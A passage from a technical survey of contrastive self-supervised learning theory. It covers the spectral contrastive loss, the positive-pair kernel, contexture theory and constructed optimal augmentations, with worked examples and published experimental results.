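| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
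| Spectral contrastive | 92.07% | 66.18% | 49.86% |
| SimCLR | 90.60% | 63.88% | 48.12% |
| SimSiam | 91.40% | 65.87% | 46.76% |

After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the spectral loss, with only 384 images per batch, reached 66.97% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR and 68.1% for SimSiam. Newer methods have since scored much higher.

The results show that the spectral loss was competitive in its day, so the theory is about a method that people could have used in practice. The experiments do not test the theorem, because they did not measure $\alpha$ or $\rho$. The probes also used the features before the networks' projection head, whereas the theorem is about the output that enters the loss.

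### Using the bound on real images

A small value of $\alpha/\rho^2$ guarantees good features for the task, but a large value does not mean that the features are bad. In the shape task, for example, the bound is 0.60 but the true error is 0.05. To show that an augmentation biases the features, one has to find out which functions the encoder keeps, as in the colour task, or run an experiment.

Nobody can compute the bound for real photographs either. Finding $\rho$ would mean searching every partition of an exponentially large set of views, with edge weights that nobody observes. It seems reasonable to assume that photographs of cats and dogs form few clusters and that the classes rarely overlap, but this is much less clear for similar breeds or subtle signs of disease.

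Shen and colleagues tried to estimate connectivity indirectly by training classifiers to tell apart augmented images from two groups, such as clock photos and clock sketches. They assumed that groups that are harder to tell apart have more links between them. On DomainNet, a collection of objects in four visual styles, the classifiers erred 27.4% of the time when only the style differed, 32.9% when only the object differed and 25.1% when both did. This ordering fits the condition in their theory, though the error rate when only the style differed was just 2.3 percentage points higher than when both did. They also caution that small training sets may have inflated the estimates.

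Ratios of these error rates accounted for 78% of the variation in how well features transferred between 12 pairs of styles. This is suggestive at best, because the fit has two parameters and only 12 points. Shen and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the connections directly. They trained encoders on subsets of images chosen to weaken the connections between groups, and accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

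## Theorems on the functions that different losses learn

HaoChen and colleagues designed the spectral contrastive loss to recover the leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph. SimCLR and most other methods use different losses, and it isn't obvious that these losses learn the same thing. In *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) proved that several common losses have the same target, which depends only on the originals and the augmentation distribution.

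### One target for three losses

A contrastive loss compares scores for pairs of views. A score is a kernel if it equals the dot product of two vectors, one for each view, which may have infinitely many entries. The spectral loss uses the kernel $f(x)^\top f(x')$. For InfoNCE, Johnson and colleagues include the exponential and the temperature in the score, so the kernel is $\exp(f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau)$. They do the same for a logistic loss, which trains the network to classify single pairs as positive or negative.

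The target in all three cases is the positive-pair kernel,

$$K_+(x,x') = \frac{p_+(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')},$$

where $p_+(x,x')$ is the probability that $x$ and $x'$ form a positive pair. This is the ratio that van den Oord and colleagues had found for InfoNCE. It equals 1 when two views occur together exactly as often as chance would bring them together. Take the four coloured shapes again, with colour flips at $p = 0.4$ and shape flips at $q = 0.05$. The kernel is about 1.88 for a red circle paired with another red circle and 0.18 for a red circle paired with a blue square.

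To see that the ratio is a kernel, give each view a vector with one entry per original $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \bar{x})\sqrt{p(\bar{x})}}{p(x)}.$$

The dot product of two such vectors is $K_+$. If no original can produce both views, their vectors are at right angles.

| Loss | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | $f(x)^\top f(x')$ | $K_+$ |
| Logistic | $\exp(f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau)$ | $K_+$ |
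| InfoNCE | $\exp(f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau)$ | $K_+$ times a constant |

The previous section completed the square for the spectral loss. For the logistic loss, suppose that half of the pairs are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is positive are $p_+(x,x')$ to $p(x)p(x')$, and the loss is smallest when the score equals these odds. InfoNCE only compares candidates with each other, so multiplying all their scores by the same number doesn't change the loss. This number can differ between disconnected parts of the augmentation graph. Adding a small amount of the logistic loss determines it.

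These scores are the best that any function could give, and a real encoder may not be able to produce them. With $d$ outputs, the spectral loss can only reach the best rank-$d$ approximation. If outputs have length one, as in SimCLR, the exponential score always lies between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$, so it can't be zero for two views with no common original. Two losses with the same target may therefore lead to different features.

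### How much a function changes between views

Johnson and colleagues study the target through the random walk from the previous section, which they call the positive-pair Markov chain. Each step moves from a view to a random positive partner, so a function that hardly changes between positive partners changes slowly along the walk. The walk's eigenfunctions $f_i$ are those from the first section, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.

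Scale the eigenfunctions so that each has a mean square of 1, and choose them so that the product of any two averages to zero. Any function on views is then a sum $g = \sum_i c_i f_i$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x) - g(x^+))^2\right] = \sum_i (2 - 2\lambda_i)\,c_i^2.$$

The proof begins by expanding the square, which gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)g(x^+)]$. The first expectation is $\sum_i c_i^2$. Averaging $g$ over positive partners multiplies each $c_i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the second expectation is $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$.

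In the four-image example, let $g$ be 1 for red views and −1 for blue ones. This function has eigenvalue 0.04, so the formula gives 1.92. Direct calculation gives the same value, because positive partners differ in colour 48% of the time, the squared difference is 4 when they do, and 0.48 × 4 = 1.92. For shape, which has eigenvalue 0.81, the formula gives only 0.38.

### The best features when the task is unknown

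Someone who trains an encoder often doesn't know the later task. Johnson and colleagues assume only that the target function changes little between views, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x) - g(x^+))^2\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

This assumption holds whenever a single view is enough to predict the label well. If a function $g$ predicts the label with mean squared error $e$, and the augmentation does not depend on the label, then $g$ changes by at most $2e$ between positive partners. The assumption fails, or needs a large $\varepsilon$, when the augmentation destroys information that the task requires.

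Now consider a game. A player picks $d$ features, an adversary picks the worst target that meets the assumption, and the player fits the best linear probe. The theorem is that the player should pick the $d$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The mean squared error in the worst case is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1 - \lambda_{d+1})}.$$

This property is called minimax optimality, because the choice minimises the maximum error. Each unit of $c_i^2$ uses up $2 - 2\lambda_i$ of the adversary's limit $\varepsilon$. Against the top $d$ eigenfunctions, the adversary causes the most error by using all of $\varepsilon$ on $f_{d+1}$, because it uses the least $\varepsilon$ per unit of any function that the features lack. Any other set of $d$ features is also orthogonal to some combination of the first $d+1$ eigenfunctions. That combination uses no more $\varepsilon$ per unit of squared norm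 than $f_{d+1}$ does, so the maximum error is at least as large.

With two features in the four-image example, the next eigenvalue is 0.04. The colour function requires $\varepsilon = 1.92$, so the worst-case error is $1.92/(2 \times 0.96) = 1$, the function's entire variance. Features that are minimax optimal for a given augmentation can therefore be useless for a particular task.

The theorem also gives no finite guarantee if more than $d$ eigenvalues equal 1, since the adversary can then add any amount of a missing function without penalty. This happens when the graph has more than $d$ separate pieces, which can occur when different images share no views.

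Limited labels add a second source of error. Suppose the features are the top $d$ eigenfunctions, the probe learns from $n$ labelled views, and its weight vector has length at most $R$. If $R$ is large enough to allow the best weights, the expected mean absolute error exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$\frac{2dR}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\lambda_{d+1})}}.$$

More features shrink the term on the right but increase the one on the left, which only more labels can reduce.

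### Tests on data with a known answer

For most data nobody can compute $K_+$, so Johnson and colleagues built two tasks where they could. In the first, the originals are overlapping rectangles on a grid, and a view is a random grid point inside the rectangle. The second uses handwritten digits from MNIST. They took 512 images of each digit and made 64 slightly blurred, shifted and rotated copies of each. To produce a view, they chose one copy and sampled 10, 20 or 50 pixel locations from it, mostly on the pen strokes. The theorems don't require views to resemble the originals, so they still apply when a view is ten scattered dots that look little like a digit.

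They trained networks with several losses and used kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) to extract the main directions of variation from the learned scores. When applied to the exact $K_+$, kernel PCA returns each eigenfunction multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. On the rectangles, the directions extracted from networks with different losses and forms of score were all close to the true eigenfunctions. Those from untrained networks were not, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the agreement.

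Restricting the network's output made recovery worse. Cutting the output dimension from 32 to 3 blurred the eigenfunctions, and fixing the length of the output vectors, as SimCLR does, reduced the number of eigenfunctions that the network captured. Weak augmentation also made recovery worse. On MNIST with 50 pixels per view, many eigenvalues were close to 1, and the trained networks recovered only a few eigenfunctions accurately. The extraction was part of the problem, because even two runs of kernel PCA on the exact kernel increasingly disagreed.

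They also fitted classifiers to 160 labelled views and measured how often these named the wrong digit:

| Features | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact eigenfunctions | 56.4% | 38.4% | 17.8% |
| Kernel PCA on a network with the spectral loss | 58.9% | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| The same network before its projection head | 55.3% | 37.5% | 22.9% |

With 10 or 20 pixels, using exact features made little difference. With 50, the exact eigenfunctions did clearly better than this network, but another method that learns eigenfunctions directly came close to them, at 19.9%.

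Johnson and colleagues' attempts on photographs failed. Numerical errors prevented them from extracting reliable eigenfunctions from an existing SimCLR network. They then trained a network on ImageNet with the spectral loss and outputs of fixed length. Training became unstable once the squared length reached about 90, and the learned kernel did not appear to approximate $K_+$ well. Its eigenvalues summed to the squared length, which suggests that fixing the length limited how many eigenfunctions the network could learn. Proofs and small tests support the claim of a common target, but it remains unclear how closely networks trained on photographs approach that target.

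### The contexture theory

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this approach beyond contrastive learning in *Contextures*. In their terms, an input's context is whatever training associates with it. The context is a view of the original in contrastive learning, a label in supervised learning, and can be a neighbouring node in learning on graphs. The joint distribution of input and context determines what there is to learn.

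The theory's central object is the expectation operator $T$, which turns a function on contexts into a function on inputs by averaging. For views,

$$(Tg)(\bar{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x) \mid \bar{x}\right],$$

the average of $g$ over the views of the original $\bar{x}$. A companion operator $T^*$ goes the other way and averages a function of originals over the originals that could have produced a given view. Doing $T$ and then $T^*$ is the same as averaging over positive partners.

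The singular functions of $T$ come in pairs, $\mu_i$ on originals and $\nu_i$ on views. Averaging $\nu_i$ over the views of each original gives $s_i\mu_i$, where the singular value $s_i$ is the square root of the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In the four-image example, 95% of a circle's views are circles and 5% are squares, so the average shape value over those views is 0.9 times the circle's own value. The singular value is therefore 0.9 for shape, and it is 0.2 for colour. The probe can add a constant by itself, so the numbering from here on omits the constant function.

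An encoder "learns the contexture" if weighted sums of its $d$ features give the same functions as weighted sums of $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$. Zhai and colleagues prove that an encoder does this when it minimises the spectral contrastive loss, once its features are averaged over views, and also when it minimises a strict form of the VICReg loss. VICReg uses no negative pairs, so they are not essential for learning these functions.

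The augmentation fixes the target for contrastive losses and their close relatives, but not for every way of training on altered data. A denoising autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct an original from a damaged copy. With squared error as the loss, its target also depends on the dot products between originals, so functions that explain much of the variation in pixel values get priority. Similarly, classification with squared error gives large classes more weight than small ones.

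### Which tasks suit an augmentation

Zhai and colleagues define the compatibility of a task with a context. Let the target $f$ be a function on originals with mean zero, and let $u_i$ be its coefficient on $\mu_i$. The compatibility is

$$\rho(f) = \max_{g}\frac{\langle f, Tg\rangle}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}}.$$

A target's compatibility is high if some function $g$ of single views reproduces the target after averaging without being much larger than the target. In the example, shape has compatibility 0.9, and colour has 0.2 because averaging shrinks it to a fifth of its size. To reproduce colour, $g$ would have to be five times as large as colour, and it would then vary widely between views of the same original.

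Take all targets with variance 1 and compatibility at least some level $\rho_0$. The best encoder with $d$ features is one that learns the contexture, and on the worst of these targets the best probe leaves a squared error of

$$\frac{\lambda_1 - \rho_0^2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{d+1}},$$

where $\lambda_i = s_i^2$, with the same numbering. The formula holds when $\rho_0$ lies between $\sqrt{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, which in the example means between about 0.65 and 0.9. With one feature and a required compatibility of 0.8, the error is $(0.81-0.64)/(0.81-0.04)$, or about 0.22. The worst target is mostly shape, with just enough colour mixed in to bring its compatibility down to 0.8.

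Adding features lowers $\lambda_{d+1}$ and hence the error, but the worst-case error cannot fall below $1-\rho_0^2/\lambda_1$, which is 0.21 for these numbers, as long as the encoder leaves out some singular function. So, at least in the worst case, a bigger encoder cannot make up for a context that suits the task poorly.

Conversely, any encoder with $d$ features, however it is obtained, has at least the error in the formula on some target with compatibility exactly $\rho_0$. No encoder can therefore beat the formula on every target with compatibility $\rho_0$, though it can still do well on a particular incompatible task. For example, someone who knows that the task is colour can make colour a feature and have no error, but that encoder then fails on shape, which is far more compatible with the augmentation.

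Compatibility makes the idea of biased features more precise, but computing it requires the target. It is also an average over singular functions, so two tasks with the same compatibility can have very different errors with the same encoder. For example, if one target uses only $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and another mixes $\mu_1$ with $\mu_{500}$, an encoder with 100 features captures all of the first target but only part of the second.

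### Why the link between view and original should be moderate

Association is the strength of the statistical link between an original and its view. Stronger augmentation means weaker association. Association is zero when views are pure noise and reaches its maximum when each view is an exact copy of its original.

Augmentation is useless at both extremes. When views are independent of their originals, every singular value except the constant's is zero, and training has nothing to learn from. Zhai and colleagues show that when views are nearly independent of their originals, the squared singular values have a small sum, so the same result holds approximately. When views are copies of their originals, every singular value is 1. All functions are then equally invariant, so the loss does not favor object type over the brightness of one pixel.

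Strong association short of this extreme also causes problems. When the singular values fall slowly, a good encoder needs many features, and the probe then needs more labels. Some of the leading functions may also change sharply between similar originals, which makes them hard for a network to learn.

An earlier paper by Zhai and colleagues from 2023 approached the same trade-off through kernels. It treats training the encoder as approximating a space of functions that the augmentation defines, and fitting the probe as regression within that approximation. Its measure of an augmentation is the augmentation complexity $\kappa$, which satisfies

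$$\kappa^2 = \max_{\bar{x}} \sum_x \frac{p(x \mid \bar{x})^2}{p(x)}.$$

The sum is large when views of one original are rare among views in general, so that a view nearly identifies its original. $\kappa^2$ is 1 if views carry no information about their originals, and equals the number of originals if the originals are equally likely and share no views. It is never less than the sum of all the eigenvalues. In the four-image example the two are equal, at about 1.88.

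For example, suppose each original is a string of 20 plus and minus signs, all strings are equally likely, and the augmentation hides each sign with probability $m$. Each position contributes a factor of $2-m$, so $\kappa^2 = (2-m)^{20}$, which is about 220,000 when $m$ is 15%, 3,300 when it is 50% and 7 when it is 90%. Heavier masking therefore makes the learning problem much smaller, but it also narrows the range of tasks that the features suit. The function that gives the product of $k$ particular signs has eigenvalue $(1-m)^k$. For three signs, that is 0.61 with 15% masking and 0.001 with 90% masking.

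Zhai's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, which has the same main title as the joint paper, extends this measure to contexts in general and calls it context complexity. It relates the measure to the smoothness of the top singular functions, the approximation error and the estimation error. The thesis also describes ways of mixing several contexts to combine associations that are too strong or too weak into a moderate one.

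How strong the association should be depends on the task, as two experiments by Zhai and colleagues illustrate. One used abalone, a table of 4,177 shellfish with eight columns, where the context of a row was one of its nearest neighbours. The weakest of three associations gave the lowest error there, and the target lies mostly in the first five singular functions. The other experiment used random crops of MNIST digits, and the task was to decide whether a digit is greater than 4. The strongest association gave the lowest error in this case. The target spreads over many singular functions, with a similarity of nearly 0.1 even to the 150th, so it benefits from an association that preserves more of them.

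### How close trained networks come to the target

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether networks learn the functions that the theory describes. On the abalone dataset, with 30 neighbours as possible contexts, they computed the exact top 128 singular functions and trained fully connected networks of many widths and depths with VICReg. They compared the two sets of features using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any rescaling or mixing that a linear probe could undo. The correlation reached 0.9.

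Larger networks came closer to the target up to a point. With three hidden layers, alignment peaked at width 512 and then fell, probably because wider networks were harder to train in the same number of steps. Zhai and colleagues conclude that enlarging a model brings diminishing returns once it is close to the target, and that further progress needs better contexts. The argument is plausible, but an experiment on one small tabular dataset, with neighbours as contexts, is weak evidence for a claim about large models trained on images or text.

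The high correlation also depended on giving the networks extra outputs. With only 128, they suffered from dimensional collapse, so the experiment used 512 and kept the best 128 combinations. In further tests on three tabular datasets, the eigenvalues estimated from trained networks fell faster than the true ones, even with all the training data. Johnson and colleagues had seen the same on MNIST. The faster decay is likely because the architecture favours some functions over others, so the features reflect both the augmentation and the network's inductive bias. The theory does not account for this bias because it describes only the minimum of the loss.

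### Scoring an augmentation without labels

If association matters so much, one might hope to choose an augmentation from its singular values alone. Zhai and colleagues propose a score for this, also written $\tau$ but unrelated to the temperature:

$$\tau = \min_d\left[\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{d+1}} + \beta\,\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{d_0}}\right].$$

A lower score predicts a lower error. The fraction on the left comes from the error formula, with $\lambda_1$ close to 1, and falls as the encoder keeps more features. The fraction on the right rises with $d$ and is mainly a penalty for fitting a probe to more features. The paper sets the weight $\beta$ to 1 and the largest number of features $d_0$ to 512. The formula is a rule of thumb based on the theory, not a theorem.

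They tested it on 28 tables of 690 to 28,155 rows from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. They used four types of context. Two paired each row with a similar row, chosen either from its nearest neighbours or with a probability that fell with distance. The other two did the same after hiding 20% of the columns. Each type had 35 strengths, which gave 140 contexts per table. To isolate the effect of the context, they used exact singular functions as features instead of training networks.

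The score is a reasonable guide to the probe's actual error on most of the 28 tables, but it is misleading on a few. The correlation between the score and the error across the 140 contexts averaged 0.43 over the tables, with a median of 0.59. It exceeded 0.5 on 16 tables and reached 0.94 on one, but it was negative on four, with a low of −0.35. A measure that also detects curved relationships averaged 0.61, but it cannot show whether a high score goes with high or low error.

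Some of the score's failures occur when $\tau$ is close to 2, which happens when the association seems extremely weak or strong. A very weak association can still be ideal for a task that uses only a few leading functions, as on the abalone dataset. Zhai and colleagues advise against relying on the score in that range. In another case, the score ranked contexts well within each type but did not reflect that nearest-neighbour contexts performed worse than distance-based ones.

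The four-image example shows why no score of this kind can detect biased features. With a flip probability of 0.4 for colour and 0.05 for shape, the squared singular values are 0.81, 0.04 and 0.0324, and $\tau$ is about 1.96. Swapping the two probabilities changes none of these values, but a single feature now encodes colour instead of shape. The singular values measure how many functions survive the augmentation and how well, but identifying which ones survive requires examining the functions themselves or testing the features on a task.

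## Theorems on augmented samples that do not resemble the originals

The theorems so far don't require a view to look like an original, although people commonly want augmented images to pass for new data in supervised learning. In contrastive learning, a view can retain plenty of information about its original while looking like nothing in the dataset. But the guarantees for such views restrict how one can use the features afterwards.

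### Why supervised learning favours realistic views

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) developed the supervised expectation into a theory. Chen and colleagues consider a group of transformations $g$, such as all rotations, and assume that a transformed data point $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$, where $X$ includes the label. This assumption requires a rotated photograph of a bird to be exactly as likely as an upright one.

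Let $f$ be any function of the data, such as a loss or an estimate, and let $\bar{f}(x)$ be its average over all transformed copies of $x$. Under the assumption, $f(X)$ and $\bar{f}(X)$ have the same mean, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar{f}(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)\right].$$

Averaging over transformations therefore reduces variance without adding statistical bias. If the two distributions are only roughly equal, averaging still reduces variance but adds some bias, and augmentation may do more harm than good.

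For example, suppose we estimate the mean $\theta$ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from one observation $x$, and the augmentation flips the sign. The augmented estimate is the average of $x$ and $-x$, which is always 0. If $\theta = 0$, the distribution is symmetric about 0 and the estimate is exactly right. If $\theta = 0.5$, its squared error is 0.25, which is better than the expected squared error of 1 without augmentation. If $\theta = 2$, the squared error is 4, so the augmentation makes the estimate worse.

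Experiments with labelled photographs support this expectation only in part. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Their measure of realism, affinity, is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered images when it is tested on augmented validation images, minus its accuracy on unaltered ones. A very negative value means that the augmented images are far from what the classifier learned to recognize. Their second measure, diversity, is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, which is high if the augmented images are hard to fit.

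Neither measure predicted accuracy well on its own. Several augmentations with affinity below −15%, including a 45-degree rotation applied half the time, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two percentage points from a baseline of 89.7%. But among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity consistently produced higher accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) likewise concludes from several empirical studies that augmentation helps most when both measures are high.

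So unrealistic images can help even in supervised learning, though realistic ones help more when all else is equal. One likely reason for this advantage is that a supervised network has to classify unaltered images at test time, and training on very different images prepares it less well for them. The contrastive theorems mostly avoid this problem because they also test the features on views rather than unaltered images.

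### Renaming the views

Suppose we apply a fixed one-to-one map $R$ after every augmentation, replacing each view $x$ with a new object $R(x)$. The map could invert all brightness values, shuffle the pixels in a fixed order, or turn each image into a unique string of letters. The new views may look nothing like the originals.

Because $R$ is one-to-one, an original produces $R(x)$ exactly when it would have produced $x$. Positive pairs therefore keep their probabilities:

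$$p_+(R(x), R(x')) = p_+(x,x') \quad\text{and}\quad p(R(x)) = p(x).$$

The positive-pair kernel is the ratio of these probabilities, so it does not change either. For continuous views, a smooth $R$ multiplies the densities by factors that depend on how much it stretches space, but the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel.

Now let $f$ be an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and define $\tilde{f}(R(x)) = f(x)$. The partners of $R(x)$ are the renamed partners of $x$, so

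$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{f}(R(x^+)) \mid R(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x^+) \mid x\right] = \lambda f(x) = \lambda\tilde{f}(R(x)).$$

Every eigenvalue stays the same, and every eigenfunction has an exact counterpart on the new views. Averaging features over the views of an original also gives the same result as before.

This argument needs only the definitions of Johnson and colleagues, who allow views to lie in a different space from the originals. Zhai and colleagues also keep the two spaces apart. They define a second kernel, on pairs of originals:

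$$K(\bar{x},\bar{x}') = \sum_x \frac{p(x \mid \bar{x})\,p(x \mid \bar{x}')}{p(x)}.$$

It measures how readily two originals produce the same views. The sum runs over all views, so renaming them has no effect on it.

In the four-image example, let $R$ replace the red circle, blue circle, red square and blue square with the letters A, B, C and D. If colour flips with probability 0.4 and shape with probability 0.05, a red circle produces A with probability 0.57, B with 0.38, C with 0.03 and D with 0.02. The function that is 1 on A and B and −1 on C and D has eigenvalue 0.81, as shape did before the replacement. An encoder with two features learns to separate {A, B} from {C, D}, and a vote over the letters an original produces recovers its shape.

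The map must be one-to-one, because merging views can destroy information. If $R$ turned both the red circle and the red square into A, and both blue images into B, no encoder could recover shape. Converting photographs to greyscale produces images that look quite natural, but it merges views that differed only in hue. Shuffling the pixels in a fixed order makes a photograph unrecognisable but loses no information.

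Shuffling pixels can still make training harder. A convolutional network, for example, detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling moves those pixels apart. The network may therefore fail to learn the eigenfunctions even though they still exist.

### Using the features on unaltered data

The encoder in the letter example never receives a circle during training. Its output for a circle therefore does not affect the loss, and training does not determine it. The majority vote of HaoChen and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives the encoder only views.

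Applying the encoder directly to originals, as people usually do, can fail completely even when the originals and the views are the same kind of object. Let $R$ swap circles and squares but keep their colours, which is the same as raising the probability of a shape flip from 0.05 to 0.95. Two views of one original still differ in shape with probability $2(0.95)(0.05) = 0.095$, so the eigenvalue for shape is still 0.81. The labelling error, in HaoChen and colleagues' sense, is also still 0.05, because a classifier can label circles as squares and squares as circles. But affinity is −95 percentage points, because a perfect classifier of unaltered shapes would get only 5% of the views right.

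A probe trained on these views learns to give the opposite shape. Most views of a circle are squares, which the probe labels "circle", so a majority vote over the views gives the right answer. But if the encoder receives an unaltered original instead, the probe always gets it wrong, answering "square" for a circle.

Training a new probe on unaltered images fixes this example, because those images also occur as views and the encoder has learned to separate them. If the views are letters, a new probe may or may not work, depending on how the network extrapolates. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their guarantee, which assumes that the later task has the same distribution of views as training. They leave open how much is lost when the distributions differ.

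The gap is probably small for the usual crops of photographs, since a whole photograph looks much like a large, mild crop. It matters more when every view is far from the data. It is then safest to generate views at test time too and average the encoder's outputs over them, though this requires running the encoder many times per image.

### An augmentation for any chosen features

*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) reverses the usual approach by starting with the desired features and constructing an augmentation that produces them. The augmentation leaves a data point unaltered half the time and applies one fixed transformation otherwise.

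Their encoder is a kernel model, which converts an input $x$ into a fixed, possibly infinite list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and learns only weighted sums of them. Let $\Phi$ have the lists for the $n$ training points as its columns, and let $K = \Phi^\top\Phi$ contain their dot products. A target with $d$ features has the form $f^* = C\Phi^\top$ for some matrix $C$. The transformation acts on the lists and is

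$$T = \Phi C^\top (CKC^\top)^{-1} C\Phi^\top.$$

Two lines of algebra give its main properties:

$$\begin{aligned}
T^2 &= \Phi C^\top (CKC^\top)^{-1}(CKC^\top)(CKC^\top)^{-1}C\Phi^\top = T,\\
f^*T &= C\Phi^\top\Phi C^\top (CKC^\top)^{-1}C\Phi^\top = C\Phi^\top = f^*.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line means that applying $T$ twice is the same as applying it once, so $T$ is a projection. The bottom line means that the target has the same value before and after the transformation. $T$ removes everything in the sample that the target does not depend on.

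The target is also essentially the only solution. Feigin and colleagues use a version of the VICReg loss that is zero only if both views of each point have the same output and the $d$ outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Among the encoders with zero loss, take those with the smallest weights, called least-norm solutions. They have the form $f = A\Phi^\top$, so invariance under $T$ implies

$$f = fT = AKC^\top(CKC^\top)^{-1}f^*.$$

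The learned features are therefore a matrix times the target features. The variance and covariance conditions force that matrix to be invertible, so a linear probe can undo it.

The same augmentation works for the spectral contrastive loss if the loss includes an extra term that stops it from falling without limit on small batches. Minimizing this loss then requires the same agreement between views and nearly the same condition on the outputs. Barlow Twins needs a different transformation, found by solving a matrix equation.

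### A linear case

Let the data be the points $(2,5)$ and $(1,-3)$, let $\phi(x) = x$, and let the target be the first coordinate, $x_1$. The target has weight vector $(1,0)$, so the formula gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The transformation moves $(2,5)$ to $(2,0)$ and $(1,-3)$ to $(1,0)$. Both new points lie on the horizontal axis, where there are no originals.

An encoder with one output computes $ax_1 + bx_2$. Its outputs for $(2,5)$ and $(2,0)$ differ by $5b$, so making them equal requires $b = 0$. The values of $x_1$ are 2 and 1, which have variance 0.25, so an output variance of 1 requires $a = 2$ or $a = -2$. The trained encoder therefore outputs $2x_1$ or $-2x_1$, and the probe can undo the factor.

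This calculation doesn't depend on how far a view is from its original. Moving $(2,5)$ to $(2,1000)$ would also force $b$ to be zero. Moving $(2,5)$ to $(2.1,5)$ and $(1,-3)$ to $(1.1,-3)$ would instead force $a$ to be zero, although these views are very close to the data. These small changes do more damage than the large one because the task needs the first coordinate and not the second.

The least-norm assumption matters if the data have no component in some directions. Suppose each point had a third coordinate that was always zero. Any weight on that coordinate would give the same loss, and only the assumption that the encoder has the smallest possible weights would set that weight to zero. Without this assumption, the encoder might behave unpredictably on new data in which the third coordinate varies.

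Unlike the augmentation in the letter example, this one includes the unaltered points among the views. The encoder therefore trains on both originals and strange views, and one can apply it directly to originals.

### The effect of architecture

The transformation depends on the kernel, so different models get different views for the same target. Suppose a second model represents each point by $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$. It can express the same linear functions as the first model, but it measures the size of their weights differently. Projecting in its representation sets $x_1 + x_2$ to zero and keeps $x_1$:

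| Original | View for a model using $x_1$ and $x_2$ | View for a model using $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

Feigin and colleagues found the same effect with images of handwritten digits. They took features from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, and used several kernels to construct augmentations that would reproduce those features. The augmented digits did not look like the originals and clearly differed between kernels. The pictures are approximations, because a projected list $T\phi(x)$ need not correspond exactly to any image.

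They conclude that different architectures require different augmentations to learn the same features. The pictures support only the weaker claim that this construction produces different augmentations for different architectures. In the linear example, either model would learn $x_1$ from either set of views.

To test the theorems, they trained kernel models with the constructed augmentations and measured how far the learned features were from the target, allowing for rotation. On 10,000 digits, the average distance was 0.004 for the spectral loss and 0.6 for the original VICReg loss. They then tried VICReg with two target networks and three datasets. Random features had a distance of about 120.

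| Source of the target features | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The match is very close, as the theorems predict. However, these experiments applied the transformation to the kernel's lists of numbers rather than to images. They measured agreement with the target but did not test accuracy on a later task.

### What the construction assumes

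The biggest practical obstacle is having to know the target features beforehand. Anyone with a good network for the data can use it directly and has little reason to train another to copy it. Feigin and colleagues mention cases where a target arises naturally, such as data with one direction of unusually high variance. The ideal augmentation projects the data onto that direction, but finding the direction is the original problem.

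The theorem also applies to bad targets. Even if the target features are assigned to the training points at random, the same formula produces an augmentation that leads a model to learn those features, as long as they are not redundant. The theorem therefore proves that views can lead to useful features even when they are few and strange, but it gives no reason to expect useful features from a strange view chosen at random.

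The theorem is also restricted to kernel models, whereas in a neural network the equivalent of $\phi$ usually changes during training. Feigin and colleagues show that if a network can produce the target, the target still minimises the loss, but other solutions may do so too. The theorem is a better guide to very wide networks, which behave more like kernel models.

The result here depends largely on the choice of model. In the linear example, the two originals share no views, so the augmentation graph consists of two separate pieces. An encoder that could represent any function could give each piece an arbitrary value, and those values would not determine its output at any new point. When the encoder must be linear, agreement on two pairs constrains its output across the whole plane.

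Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, restate the theorem and give a small example with an augmentation that doesn't require a known target. Their data lie on two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space, one per class. The augmentation sets each coordinate to zero with probability one half, which usually takes a point off its disc. One view in eight is the origin, which carries no information. Even so, VICReg features learned from 1,000 unlabelled points almost separated the classes. A classifier trained on 15 labelled points without these features reached about 70% accuracy.

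### Separating content from style

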